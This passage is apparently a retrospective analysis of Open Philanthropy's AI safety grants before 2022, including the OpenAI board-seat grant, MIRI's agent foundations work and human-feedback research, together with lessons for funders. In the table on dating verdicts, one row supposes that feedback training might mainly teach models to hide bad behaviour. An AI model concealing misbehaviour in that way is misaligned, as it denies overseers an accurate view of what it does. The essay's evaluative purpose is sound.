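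The results also depend on what other donors were doing. Suppose others have already put $8 million into short-horizon work and nothing into long-horizon work, so the funder's $2 million brings the field's total to $10 million. If the best short-horizon share for the field is 75%, short-horizon work should get $7.5 million, which is less than it already has. The funder should therefore put all $2 million into long-horizon work, although its own short-horizon share will then be zero.

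### Mismatches that would be faults whatever happened

A reviewer could identify several errors without knowing whether AI advanced or stalled after 2021.

- The funder said that early scenarios had more leverage, but gave short-horizon work a smaller share than their probability. If *a* is greater than *b*, the best share is always greater than *p*. At a 10% chance, only the last row of the table fails this test.
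- The funder took both early and late arrival seriously but paid for only one kind of work, and nobody else was paying for the other. With logarithmic returns, the best share is never 0% or 100% unless the funder is certain.
- The funder changed its probability and never reconsidered its spending. At threefold leverage, moving from 10% to 25% should double the short-horizon share from 25% to 50%. Staff might have had good reasons to change the portfolio slowly, but there should be some sign that they discussed it.
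- The funder called a project preparation for early AI although the project could not produce anything useful for 15 years.

The grants in the sample end in May 2020, so it can't show whether Open Philanthropy responded to GPT-3. The third error is the most important to look for in the records from late 2021.

### Can leverage excuse anything?

With *p* at 10%, a leverage ratio of 1 justifies a 10% short-horizon share and a ratio of 81 justifies a 90% share, so a defender who can choose the ratio afterwards can justify any split. The estimates from 2015 don't narrow the choice much. Combining the lowest figures that Cotton-Barratt collected makes an extra dollar for the nearer problem worth 0.12 times as much as one for the later problem, while combining the highest makes it worth 153 times as much.

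The scorers should therefore write down a range for leverage when they estimate the probability, before they see the spending. They should justify each end of the range with documents from before the decision date, and apply the same range to every grant. If a funder needs a ratio of 25 to defend the OpenAI grant and 0.26 to defend the rest, it needs separate evidence for each ratio.

Scorers can also count neglect twice. The logarithm already makes a dollar more valuable where the field is spending little, so they shouldn't also raise the leverage figure for present neglect. They can raise it for an expected difference in future spending, because that isn't part of the current budget.

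Cotton-Barratt recommended more work on the estimates because they varied so widely. Asking ten knowledgeable people about leverage would have cost almost nothing compared with a $30 million grant. Karnofsky described planning for ten, five and three years, which suggests that he thought about the subject repeatedly. If his notes contain even rough comparisons of what money could do in each case, they will be better evidence than any figure a reviewer could invent now.

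The formula doesn't cover Yudkowsky's most serious charge, because it assumes that more money does more good. If Open Philanthropy's grants made researchers less willing to speak plainly about the danger, some short-horizon work may have had negative leverage, meaning that more spending on it would have made things worse. A reviewer would have to investigate that directly, for example by comparing what grantees wrote about timelines and risk before and after funding.

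### When money was not the limit

A funder can divide its budget well and still spend too little of its capital each year. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder who can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save the money and earn interest. They compared their results with effective altruist funders' actual spending on AI risk, which they estimated at no more than 3% of available capital a year.

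| Median date for human-level AI | Best yearly spending in the 2020s | Gain over spending a constant 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25–35% of capital | 12–39% |
| 2040 | 8–18% | 6–18% |
| 2050 | 5–15% | 2–12% |

The ranges cover easy, medium and hard versions of the safety problem. Even a funder with a 2050 median should have been spending more than 3%, so a critic can argue that spending was too low without relying on how fast AI actually progressed. The likely loss was fairly small for a funder with a 2050 median and much larger for one with a 2030 median.

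Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found a similar imbalance. By the model's measure of success, a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines, then became convinced of short ones and changed its spending, gained 40%, while a funder who moved in the opposite direction gained only 20%. Expecting AI too late was therefore a worse mistake than expecting it too early, which is a reason to lean towards short timelines even when the evidence is balanced.

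Both models appeared after the period under review and depend on their makers' guesses about returns. Another model, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, recommends saving everything while AI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, and spending about 3% a year once the median date is a few decades away. The actual rate was about right by that standard. Funders' capital also grew by an estimated 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, so they could have increased their grants quickly and still spent a shrinking percentage of it.

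The usual defence of low spending is that there were too few good people and projects to fund. In 2016 Karnofsky described AI as a bigger bet that year than Open Philanthropy's other causes, in senior staff time though not necessarily in money. Shah didn't remember many ready-made projects in 2020 for warning the public about short timelines or high risk. Favaloro, a later Open Philanthropy grant-maker, reported a shortage of excellent technical safety proposals.

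If a shortage of talent limited spending, the reviewer should apply the formula to staff time as well as money. Senior staff who spent half their hours investigating short-horizon projects and rejected nearly all of them may have taken early arrival more seriously than a reviewer would infer from the grant totals. But a shortage of researchers in 2020 resulted partly from how much training funders had paid for in 2016, so a funder that cites the shortage must also show that it tried to reduce it.

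The files of rejected proposals would be the best evidence. If Open Philanthropy turned away capable people who wanted to work on short-horizon problems, and noted that their timelines were unrealistic, Yudkowsky would have the proof he lacks. If hardly any capable people wanted to do that work, Open Philanthropy could not have funded much more of it at any price.

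## Judging single bets whose results are still coming in

A funder can divide its money sensibly and still make a bad grant, so a reviewer also needs a way to judge the most disputed bets one at a time. The same five questions work for each:

1. What reasons did people write down at the time?
2. What objections had they heard, or could they have heard?
3. What followed?
4. What would probably have happened anyway?
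5. How good was the reasoning and, separately, how good is the result so far?

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI originally asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership, with general support of $10 million a year for three years. As a board member, Karnofsky would oversee safety and governance work with another director. He planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

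Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and expected a partnership to help it react to events better than any particular line of research would.

The best-known objection by then was to OpenAI's promise, made at its launch in 2015, to distribute AI widely. Scott Alexander had questioned this in an essay, "Should AI Be Open?", which Open Philanthropy listed among its sources. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with the launch statement, but believed OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view. It seems to have been right, since court documents later showed that co-founder Ilya Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer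 to building AI.

Few other objections are on record. Vipul Naik, who compiles data on donations, posted about the grant on 31 March 2017, so a reviewer could start there. Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *What just happened?*, found very little public criticism of AI companies from the safety community before ChatGPT. He admits that he strongly downvoted one critical post and thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. If others felt the same way, the shortage of written objections makes the grant look less controversial than it was.

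The grant page discloses that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to decide that OpenAI and DeepMind were the organisations to get close to, so some of the advice about OpenAI's importance may have come from OpenAI employees. The advice could still be correct, but a few independent opinions would have cost very little compared with the $30 million grant.

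Reviewers can't assume that other grants were free of such ties. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017 the funder stopped publishing most disclosures and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect people's privacy. For earlier grants, reviewers should look for archived copies of the pages.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week. Karnofsky had already left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. Stephen Fowler later argued on the forum LessWrong that the grant had been so obviously bad in advance that people should lose trust in everyone involved. He wrote that private companies rarely turn down huge profits, so OpenAI was always likely to put progress ahead of safety. He added that the board had failed to remove Altman, and that the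 grant had made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people to work there.

Shlegeris replied that Open Philanthropy's purpose in making the grant wasn't to speed OpenAI up, and Fowler agreed. But Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. In another reply, someone pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would stay out. If he had, many of the same critics would probably now count the board seat as a success. Fowler's argument about profits doesn't depend on how that week ended, so a reviewer should take it most seriously.

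Karnofsky told Dwarkesh Patel that the board seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance for a few years at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. If the purpose was early influence, the events of 2023 are only indirect evidence of whether he achieved it. Better evidence would come from the reviews Open Philanthropy planned in 2017, with informal ones each year and a deeper one after three years. These were meant to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

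OpenAI already had other donors, so it would probably have carried on without the grant, though perhaps more slowly. Ngo notes that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but more than 20% of the $133 million they actually gave, according to TechCrunch. Nobody could have known that total in March 2017. But OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies that it spent about $32 million overall. At $10 million a year, the grant would have covered nearly a third of that. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, and a reviewer can ask what budget figures it had seen.

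Ngo thinks the endorsement mattered more than the money. He argues that the field could more easily have rejected OpenAI's approach to safety if respected safety researchers hadn't been associated with the company. This is plausible but hard to test, especially since some of those researchers might have joined OpenAI anyway.

The reasoning was partly sound. Paying for influence over a company that might become extremely important was sensible for a funder that took seriously the chance that advanced AI would arrive early. But the page has two omissions that would be faults even if AI had stalled. It doesn't discuss how the grant might do harm, for example by speeding up a race, or what would happen to the funder's influence if Karnofsky had to leave. Open Philanthropy's page on a $500,000 grant to MIRI has a section on risks and reservations, while the page on this grant, which was 60 times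 larger, has none. Review by the grantee doesn't explain the difference, because staff at each organisation reviewed the page about their own grant before publication.

As of December 2026, the result looks disappointing for governance, because the board the grant was meant to strengthen could not uphold its most important decision. It is still unclear whether the grant did more good than harm.

### MIRI's theory of agency

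MIRI's main research programme in 2016 was *agent foundations*, its theory of ideal reasoning. Open Philanthropy investigated this work before making its first grant to MIRI that year. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed parts of five recent results that MIRI submitted, and programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the five results together were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

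The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This complicates the claim that long timelines shaped the portfolio, because the possibility of early transformative AI counted against a long-horizon project. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

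The funder gave that much partly because hardly anyone was qualified to judge the research, so its own low opinion might be wrong. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on how to give machines the right values, and to compensate staff for the time they spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

Before the review, MIRI objected that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made real progress. If that was true, their low opinion gave Open Philanthropy very little evidence about whether it had. Anyone judging the bet now should compare that opinion with the opinion of Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

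Ngo now argues that MIRI's early warnings about AI should have earned it generous funding, and that Open Philanthropy favoured prestigious institutions instead. He cites Dewey's 2017 argument that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers, most of whom didn't yet take the risk seriously. Ngo has a stake in the question because he works on agent foundations, although he was fairly dismissive of that work during his first five years in the field.

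The first grant cost MIRI less than the argument might suggest, because Open Philanthropy (2017) raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. MIRI therefore received about $1.75 million over the first two years instead of $3 million. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) then recorded a further $2.65 million over two years. That is about $540,000 more than the figure in the earlier table of grants, which came from the chronology. A full review should use the funder's number.

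Ngo says MIRI's plan "failed gracefully" because its researchers tried to understand intelligence before building anything powerful, so they hadn't made the world more dangerous when they made too little progress. Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to the same discussions, answered that theory was only the first step. Around 2013, MIRI planned for a small team to build an AI that would repeatedly improve itself, and Dai couldn't remember MIRI clearly retracting that plan until much later. He also recalled a former employee telling him that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious attempt to build general AI. Dai thought a bigger grant in 2016 would have supported that attempt.

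Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating this, but in his next post he cited Dai's comment and wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had been trying to build such an AI. If Dai is right, the plan's failure did little harm partly because the plan never got past its first step. A funder in 2016 would also have had to consider what MIRI might do if the theory succeeded. However, Dai's evidence about 2016 is second-hand, and he adds that MIRI was by then moving towards a more limited AI designed for specific tasks.

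An early contributor to agent foundations, whose work underlies one of its best-known results on cooperation between programs, more modestly described it as an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems that companies are building now. Ngo hopes that a theory of intelligence could still help align neural networks that people built without understanding them. He compares sceptics to someone before Newton who assumed physics was too messy for simple laws. But people also hoped for simple laws in fields that never produced any, so the comparison shows only that such a theory is possible.

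MIRI would have continued without the 2016 grant, since it expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors that year and planned to spend about that much. The later grants probably made more difference, because from 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy reasoned well. It sought outside opinions, explained its doubts and increased its support when a respected researcher gave a much better review. The main weakness was that it relied on a test whose result MIRI had predicted. As of December 2026, the bet's result is poor if the aim was to make today's AI safer, and undecided if the aim was a theory for later systems.

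AI systems that can do research mathematics might change the second part of that verdict by solving problems that MIRI's small staff could not. That would address Open Philanthropy's 2016 doubt that progress was slow, but not its doubt that the problems were very relevant to safety. It also wouldn't show that a bigger grant in 2016 would have been wise, unless slower human work at the time would have made the later work easier.

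### Learning from human feedback

There was no single decision to fund *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, so a reviewer has to judge it as a research programme. In the usual method, a language model writes several answers to a question and a person chooses the best. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the second model rates highly.

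Christiano and others hoped this would be a step towards supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check by themselves. According to *What just happened?*, around 2018 Christiano proposed combining many AI systems trained to imitate people, on the theory that if each one was safe, the combination would be too. Yudkowsky objected that this hid the hard part of the problem in how the systems would work together. He argued that the research might not make AI safe, which is different from the later complaint that it made AI products arrive sooner.

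The researchers began with simple behaviours in toy environments and later moved to language models. In January 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A researcher who had been on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it used the same question-and-answer format and feedback training as WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that could browse the internet.

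Christiano doesn't think human feedback was very important to ChatGPT's success. He believes that training the model only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo disagrees, and says Oliver Habryka explained well what is wrong with Christiano's defence. He points to the preference for the much smaller model, and to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says wasn't trained on human feedback and gave fairly unhinged answers.

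The comparison between the small and large models supports Ngo only if the large one had already learned from good examples, as he believes. If people compared the small model with ordinary GPT-3, the results don't test Christiano's claim. Even a large improvement in quality wouldn't show how much earlier ChatGPT appeared, because a somewhat worse chatbot might have caused nearly as much excitement.

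Christiano's second defence relies on the idea of an *overhang*, a stock of unused improvements that somebody could later apply all at once. Without human feedback, he argues, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. Ngo replies that early progress usually leaves more time for further progress, and that Christiano himself expects AI to speed up AI research, which would make early gains compound. He also complains that safety researchers have used similar arguments to justify speeding up almost every input to AI. The overhang argument isn't absurd, but anyone relying on it should say in advance which later slowdown they expect, so that others can check whether it happens.

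People usually argue that another company would soon have released something similar anyway. Ngo notes that many of the likely competitors also employed researchers who justified their work as safety research, and who could have said the same about OpenAI. Suppose three companies each have an independent 60% chance of releasing a popular chatbot within a year. The chance that at least one does is 94% (1 − 0.4^3). If one company holds back, the chance falls only to 84%, so its researchers can fairly say that they made little difference. If all three hold back, the chance falls to zero, so the same argument may not excuse the field as a whole.

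A commenter on Ngo's retrospective offered a different defence, arguing that when AI was weak, improving it was much easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to its importance was bound to make some people race to build it. There may have been no practical way to get much more safety for each step of general progress. Critics would need to name an alternative that looked promising in 2018. The obvious candidate is agent foundations, which has the weaknesses already described.

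The purpose of the research was sound, because people need some way to get AI systems to do what they want, however soon advanced AI arrives. The planning looks weaker, since Ngo sees very little difference between the engineering work and what someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done. A careful team would have written down which results would count as progress in safety and not just as a better product, and a reviewer should ask whether any team did. As of December 2026, human feedback has clearly helped make language models useful. It is still unclear how far it sped up the industry and whether the gain in control was worth that.

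### Why the review date matters

A reviewer might have called the 2017 grant a triumph the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and a failure a week later. The timing of a review matters even more for research, because some kinds of work take much longer than others to prove useful.

Two American studies from the 1960s show how far such verdicts can differ. In Project Hindsight, the Defense Department examined 20 recent weapons and pieces of military equipment and asked what made them better than the systems they replaced. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports that its teams, which considered only work done after the Second World War, identified 710 contributing research "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it. Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science.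 Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research with no particular use in mind.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, responded with a study called TRACES. Its researchers traced civilian inventions such as the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, in some cases back to the 1850s. They classified about 70% of the events that led to these inventions as "non-mission" research, done for understanding rather than for an application. Those events were most common 20 to 30 years before the invention.

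The different spans explain some of the disagreement, and the TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Twenty years before an invention, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the events in research aimed at an application. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission. A 20-year limit would leave 21 of those 70 and between 19 and 30 of the other 30, assuming that development work came no earlier than the applied research. The non-mission share would then fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

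That is a big drop, but the figure is still far above 0.3%. Most of the remaining gap must come from other choices. Project Hindsight counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so it left out the physics that both generations shared. TRACES looked at completely new inventions, and its teams classified events without detailed common rules. Each sponsor also had an interest in its own result. Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, argues that the National Science Foundation used very unscientific studies to discredit the Defense Department's more objective one. But the Defense Department's own report warned against drawing conclusions about the value of the whole base of scientific knowledge, and Sherwin and Isenson did not dispute the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

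The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. If AI safety is at all similar, a review in 2026 could find many of the benefits of human feedback research but may be too early to find those of agent foundations. It would therefore tend to favour human feedback even if both were equally good bets.

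MIRI's defenders can't extend the deadline forever, though. A theory meant to make the first transformative AI safe has to be ready before somebody builds that AI, whereas a physics discovery can still be useful after 50 years. If transformative AI is built in 2032, a result in 2045 may be excellent mathematics and still have failed to do what Open Philanthropy funded it to do.

### Dating the verdict

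A reviewer judging an unfinished bet should date the verdict and name the evidence that would reverse it. The table does this for the three bets, using results as of December 2026.

| Bet | Would make the result look better | Would make it look worse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant | Board papers or staff accounts showing that Karnofsky changed an important safety decision | Evidence that the money or endorsement substantially sped up OpenAI, with no such change in return |
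| Agent foundations | A safety method for neural networks that depends on one of its results | Transformative AI arriving before anyone finds a use for the theory, or proof that MIRI used the grants to try to build powerful AI |
| Human feedback | Evidence that imitation alone would have produced a similar ChatGPT at about the same time, or that feedback methods keep working on much stronger systems | Records showing that competitors were years behind, or that feedback mainly teaches models to hide bad behaviour |

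Newly available documents written before the decision, such as a memo in which Open Philanthropy weighed the risk of speeding up OpenAI, can reverse the verdict on reasoning. Later events can change that verdict only through the kind of calculated revision described earlier, which is usually small.

The reviewer should also set the date of the next review in advance. Otherwise critics and defenders can each wait for favourable news before reopening the question.

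## Deciding which lessons carry over to other portfolios

Reviewers of the pre-2022 portfolio usually want advice for the next one. Three tests help exclude advice that would have worked only because AI took off in 2022.

- *The date test:* a funder could have followed the lesson using what it knew on the decision date.
- *The stall test:* the lesson would still be sound if AI progress had stalled in 2022. It needn't have paid off in that case.
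- *The other-cases test:* the lesson has support from somewhere besides this portfolio, ideally from cases that nobody picked because they turned out well.

### Popular lessons that fail

The lesson critics draw most often is to assume short timelines. A funder could have done that in 2017, so the lesson passes the test of being usable at the time. But if AI had stalled, reviewers would now be telling funders to ignore hype, citing the same evidence from 2017. Assuming fast progress also works badly for other technologies. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture.

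"Listen to the people who were right" fails the date test, because nobody could pick those people out in advance.

Defenders' favourite lesson is to back strange causes early. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) quotes Alexander Berger as saying the funder's early AI bets "look quite prescient". Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives examples. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a students' side project that trained five people in its first round. The project became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Early grants to campaigners for more housing also did well.

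These are real successes, but Berger chose them because they succeeded. To find out whether early bets usually succeed, a reviewer would have to list all the small grants from those years, including the forgotten ones. Berger also says that many of the best grantees didn't look special at first, so a funder who accepts the lesson still has to work out which strange projects to back.

The table gives a verdict on these lessons and on five that do better.

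| Proposed lesson | Date test | Stall test | Other-cases test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume short timelines | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Listen to the people who were right | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Back strange causes early | Passes | Passes if the funder can afford many failures | Unproven |
| Weigh scenarios by probability and leverage | Passes | Passes | Passes, mainly on mathematical grounds |
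| Publish distributions and sensitivity analyses | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Prefer bets that do little harm if wrong | Passes | Passes | Passes, with exceptions |
| Keep reserves and staff ready to expand | Passes | Passes if the cost is modest | Passes |
| Decide in advance what will trigger a review | Passes | Passes | Some support |

### How quickly Open Philanthropy responded

A reviewer can criticise a funder for updating slowly without relying on hindsight, by comparing when the funder's beliefs changed with when its staffing and spending did.

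Open Philanthropy was thinking about timelines when GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls joining a new team there in early 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its priorities, and a summary of the team's hypotheses that began "AI soon, AI fast". Cotra released her draft report four months after GPT-3. In early 2021 she was still a research analyst, not a grant-maker.

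Spending was also rising. Claire Zabel, who ran the team that recruits people to work on long-term risks, reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. She attributed the growth to having more money available and to her earlier grants, which seemed to be working. She did not cite GPT-3 as a reason.

In a March 2024 review, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) reported that its grants for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. Each person was therefore handling about three and a half times as much money.

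Technical grantmaking was especially thinly staffed. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who had studied MIRI's agenda, left before May 2021. Cotra started making technical grants in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and for some time nobody else at Open Philanthropy worked mainly on them. Technical grants peaked in 2022, so somebody must have approved them in between, but it isn't clear that anyone did so full-time.

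In autumn 2024 an outsider added up the technical safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database. The total for the year so far was $28 million, and 68% of it went to evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do. Funding for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

That exaggerates the fall, because the database was missing recent grants. The outsider's figures imply that other technical grants came to about $45 million in 2022 (28 × 0.32 / 0.2). *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put the full 2024 total at roughly $50 million, about half of it for benchmarks. The letter a year later put the total at $46 million. If the benchmarks account for nearly all the evaluation money, the rest came to between $21 million and $25 million, so the fall was closer to 50%. The count also left out money that another team spent on training researchers.

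Even so, technical spending did not grow while AI was advancing quickly and Cotra was moving her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. It then more than tripled to $157 million, across more than 200 grants, in 2025, over two years after ChatGPT and about five after GPT-3.

### Why the response was slow

Berger wrote that the organisation had spent too slowly in 2024 and was "now playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and the organisation's slowness to see how AI progress was changing the value of new grants. Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, had earlier explained that they depended on the number of grant-makers, which hiring had limited.

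Cotra described the same period from the inside in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Karnofsky, her manager, stepped away around the time she moved into grant-making, and the remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. She wrote a memo proposing that grant-makers understand the research in more depth before funding it. She wanted the leaders to debate it with her, but they more or less let her try it despite their doubts. She also found hiring and managing hard, and thought she might have finished one round of grants faster alone.

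Money was tight for part of this period. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major funder of the same field, collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. But it then concluded from its own analysis that these changes, on balance, strengthened the case for spending more on those risks, so a shortage of money doesn't explain what happened in 2024.

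A shortage of good projects is harder to rule out. The 2025 increase followed an open call for proposals and a faster approval process, which suggests that an earlier call might also have found plenty to fund. But Coefficient Giving says more capable models had made safety experiments easier by then. The field had also grown, so many of the 2025 projects may not have been possible in 2022.

Disappointment with earlier research could have been a good reason to wait. If so, someone should have written that reason down when they decided to wait, and a reviewer should ask to see that record.

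Berger made his admission after AI had surged, when it was easy to wish he had spent more. Zabel's is better evidence because she wrote it in 2022, before ChatGPT. She thought she should have hired more people sooner, and that most of her mistakes came from adjusting too slowly to a change. But she was writing while FTX's money still seemed plentiful, and anyone who had followed her advice without keeping a reserve would have been in trouble by the end of the year.

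If AI had stalled, people would probably have praised Open Philanthropy for keeping its technical team small, but they would have had less reason to praise it for never deciding how big the team should be. The criticism that would still hold is therefore only that Open Philanthropy should have chosen a staffing level, and recorded why, after GPT-3 and again as its staff shortened their timelines. If the files contain such a decision, this criticism fails, even if the decision was to wait.

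The funder's work on lead poisoning is a second case. Open Philanthropy had considered the problem since 2019 and received a report it had commissioned in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start work in earnest. It made only three lead-related grants in the meantime. First it thought GiveWell had the problem covered, then it wanted more research, and then it waited for a budget review. In the March 2024 review, Berger called each decision reasonable in isolation and the total delay "painfully long".

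The same organisation was responsible for both delays, so they may reflect a habit of its own rather than a problem common to all funders. But work on lead poisoning doesn't depend on forecasting AI progress, so wrong AI timelines can't fully explain the habit.

### Weighing scenarios and publishing the weights

The rule of weighing each scenario by its probability and leverage applies to any cause. The split between short-horizon and long-horizon work does not carry over, because the probabilities and leverage will be different for another portfolio.

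Zabel thought it was often useful to act as though you were in a world where you could make an unusually large difference, but she worried that this could mean missing difficult ways to help in more hopeless worlds, or doing harm there by accident. She also admitted that she flinched from the most pessimistic arguments about AI because they frightened her. A funder might likewise rate their leverage in a scenario as low because the scenario is unpleasant to think about, so someone less invested in the answer should check the estimate.

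The method also works only on projects that someone has already proposed. Coefficient Giving says that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or effectively help start the organisation. A funder dividing its money among existing proposals would never have considered those grants.

Publishing a range of forecasts, with the spending that would suit each, makes it harder to forget the unlikely ones. Cotra used a single rate of algorithmic progress, which obscured one such possibility. Publishing the reasons for the forecasts also lets reviewers find out what went wrong. For example, Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

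The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated one accounts for only about a fifth of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected.

Openness has drawbacks. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy once hoped to publish the grants it rejected, with its reasons, but soon gave up the idea. As AI became a bigger industry, the funder also gained opponents who searched its writing for anything embarrassing. A funder in that position can keep the full record private and publish only a hash of it.

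### Bets that do little harm if wrong

When two bets look about equally good, a funder should choose the one that would do less harm if it failed. This rule doesn't depend on how AI turned out, but the harm from a failure can be hard to judge.

Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX was promising the field huge sums. It agreed beforehand with the grantee that it could ask for a sale if the venue proved poor value. After FTX collapsed, the venue no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard, so the funder asked for the sale. The money was largely recoverable, but critics had already made the "castle" a symbol of hypocrisy, which hurt the reputations of people who had nothing to do with the purchase.

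Berger's verdict on the grant is a good example of judging a decision by what could be known at the time. He didn't think the grant was a mistake just because it fell below a standard set later. He argued that if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected funding halves, it wasn't spending aggressively enough before. But he faulted himself for not foreseeing the damage to other people's reputations and for not objecting.

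Policy work can also do harm that is hard to undo. Berger wondered whether overreach by safety advocates had contributed to the backlash against AI regulation. He noted that the first version of a Californian bill had mobilised some thoughtful opponents, though he thought some opposition was probably inevitable.

A funder that refuses every bet with a possible downside will do very little, and the people it could have helped will be worse off. The delay on lead poisoning was probably the more harmful mistake, even though it didn't visibly damage anyone's reputation.

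### Reserves and spare staff

Spare capacity is only worth having if it costs less than the expected loss from being unprepared. Suppose two extra grant-makers would cost a total of $1.8 million over three years, and there is a 25% chance that the field grows rapidly in that time. If it does, they would let the funder give away $50 million one year earlier, which would make that money do 20% more good, a gain worth $10 million. The expected gain is 0.25 × $10 million = $2.5 million, which is more than the grant-makers cost, so the funder should hire them. If the chance were 10%, the expected gain would be only $1 million, and the funder should wait.

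The numbers are invented, but a funder could have made the same calculation in 2020 using its own figures. It would also have had to allow for how long hiring takes. Open Philanthropy's 2024 search for a senior technical grant-maker failed, and Coefficient Giving now competes for staff with AI companies where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year.

Small grants can create spare capacity outside the funder's own organization. MATS cost little in 2019, so the loss would have been small if AI had stalled, and it could later train far more people than its founders first planned.

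Financial reserves help in an emergency only if they keep their value during it. Much of Open Philanthropy's loss in 2022 came from shares in Meta, which its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had held since co-founding the company as Facebook. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both have a lot of money in AI.

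Another commenter suggested that this may not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some long-term savings invested in AI, but a poor one for keeping the money for next year's grants there, because researchers will still need their salaries if share prices fall.

### Deciding in advance when to look again

Berger and Oehlsen say the funder aims to adapt its strategy as it learns. That is sensible, but nobody can check whether the funder has done so unless it has named a date or an event.

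Without one, it is easy to wait. In the 2026 letter, Berger admits that he began each of the last few years accepting that AI progress might not slow down, but on some level expecting that it would. He was wrong each year, and he didn't describe fast progress as the default until early 2026.

The forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for in 2021 would have made a good trigger for reviewing its plans. Forecasters gave a 90% range for each of four benchmarks, so if they were well calibrated, each result had a 10% chance of falling outside its range. Suppose Open Philanthropy had promised a review if at least two of the four results fell outside their ranges. The chance of a false alarm would have been about 5% if the results were independent, and 10% if they always moved together.

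AI scored above the forecasters' ranges on MATH and MMLU, so the review would have begun in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT.

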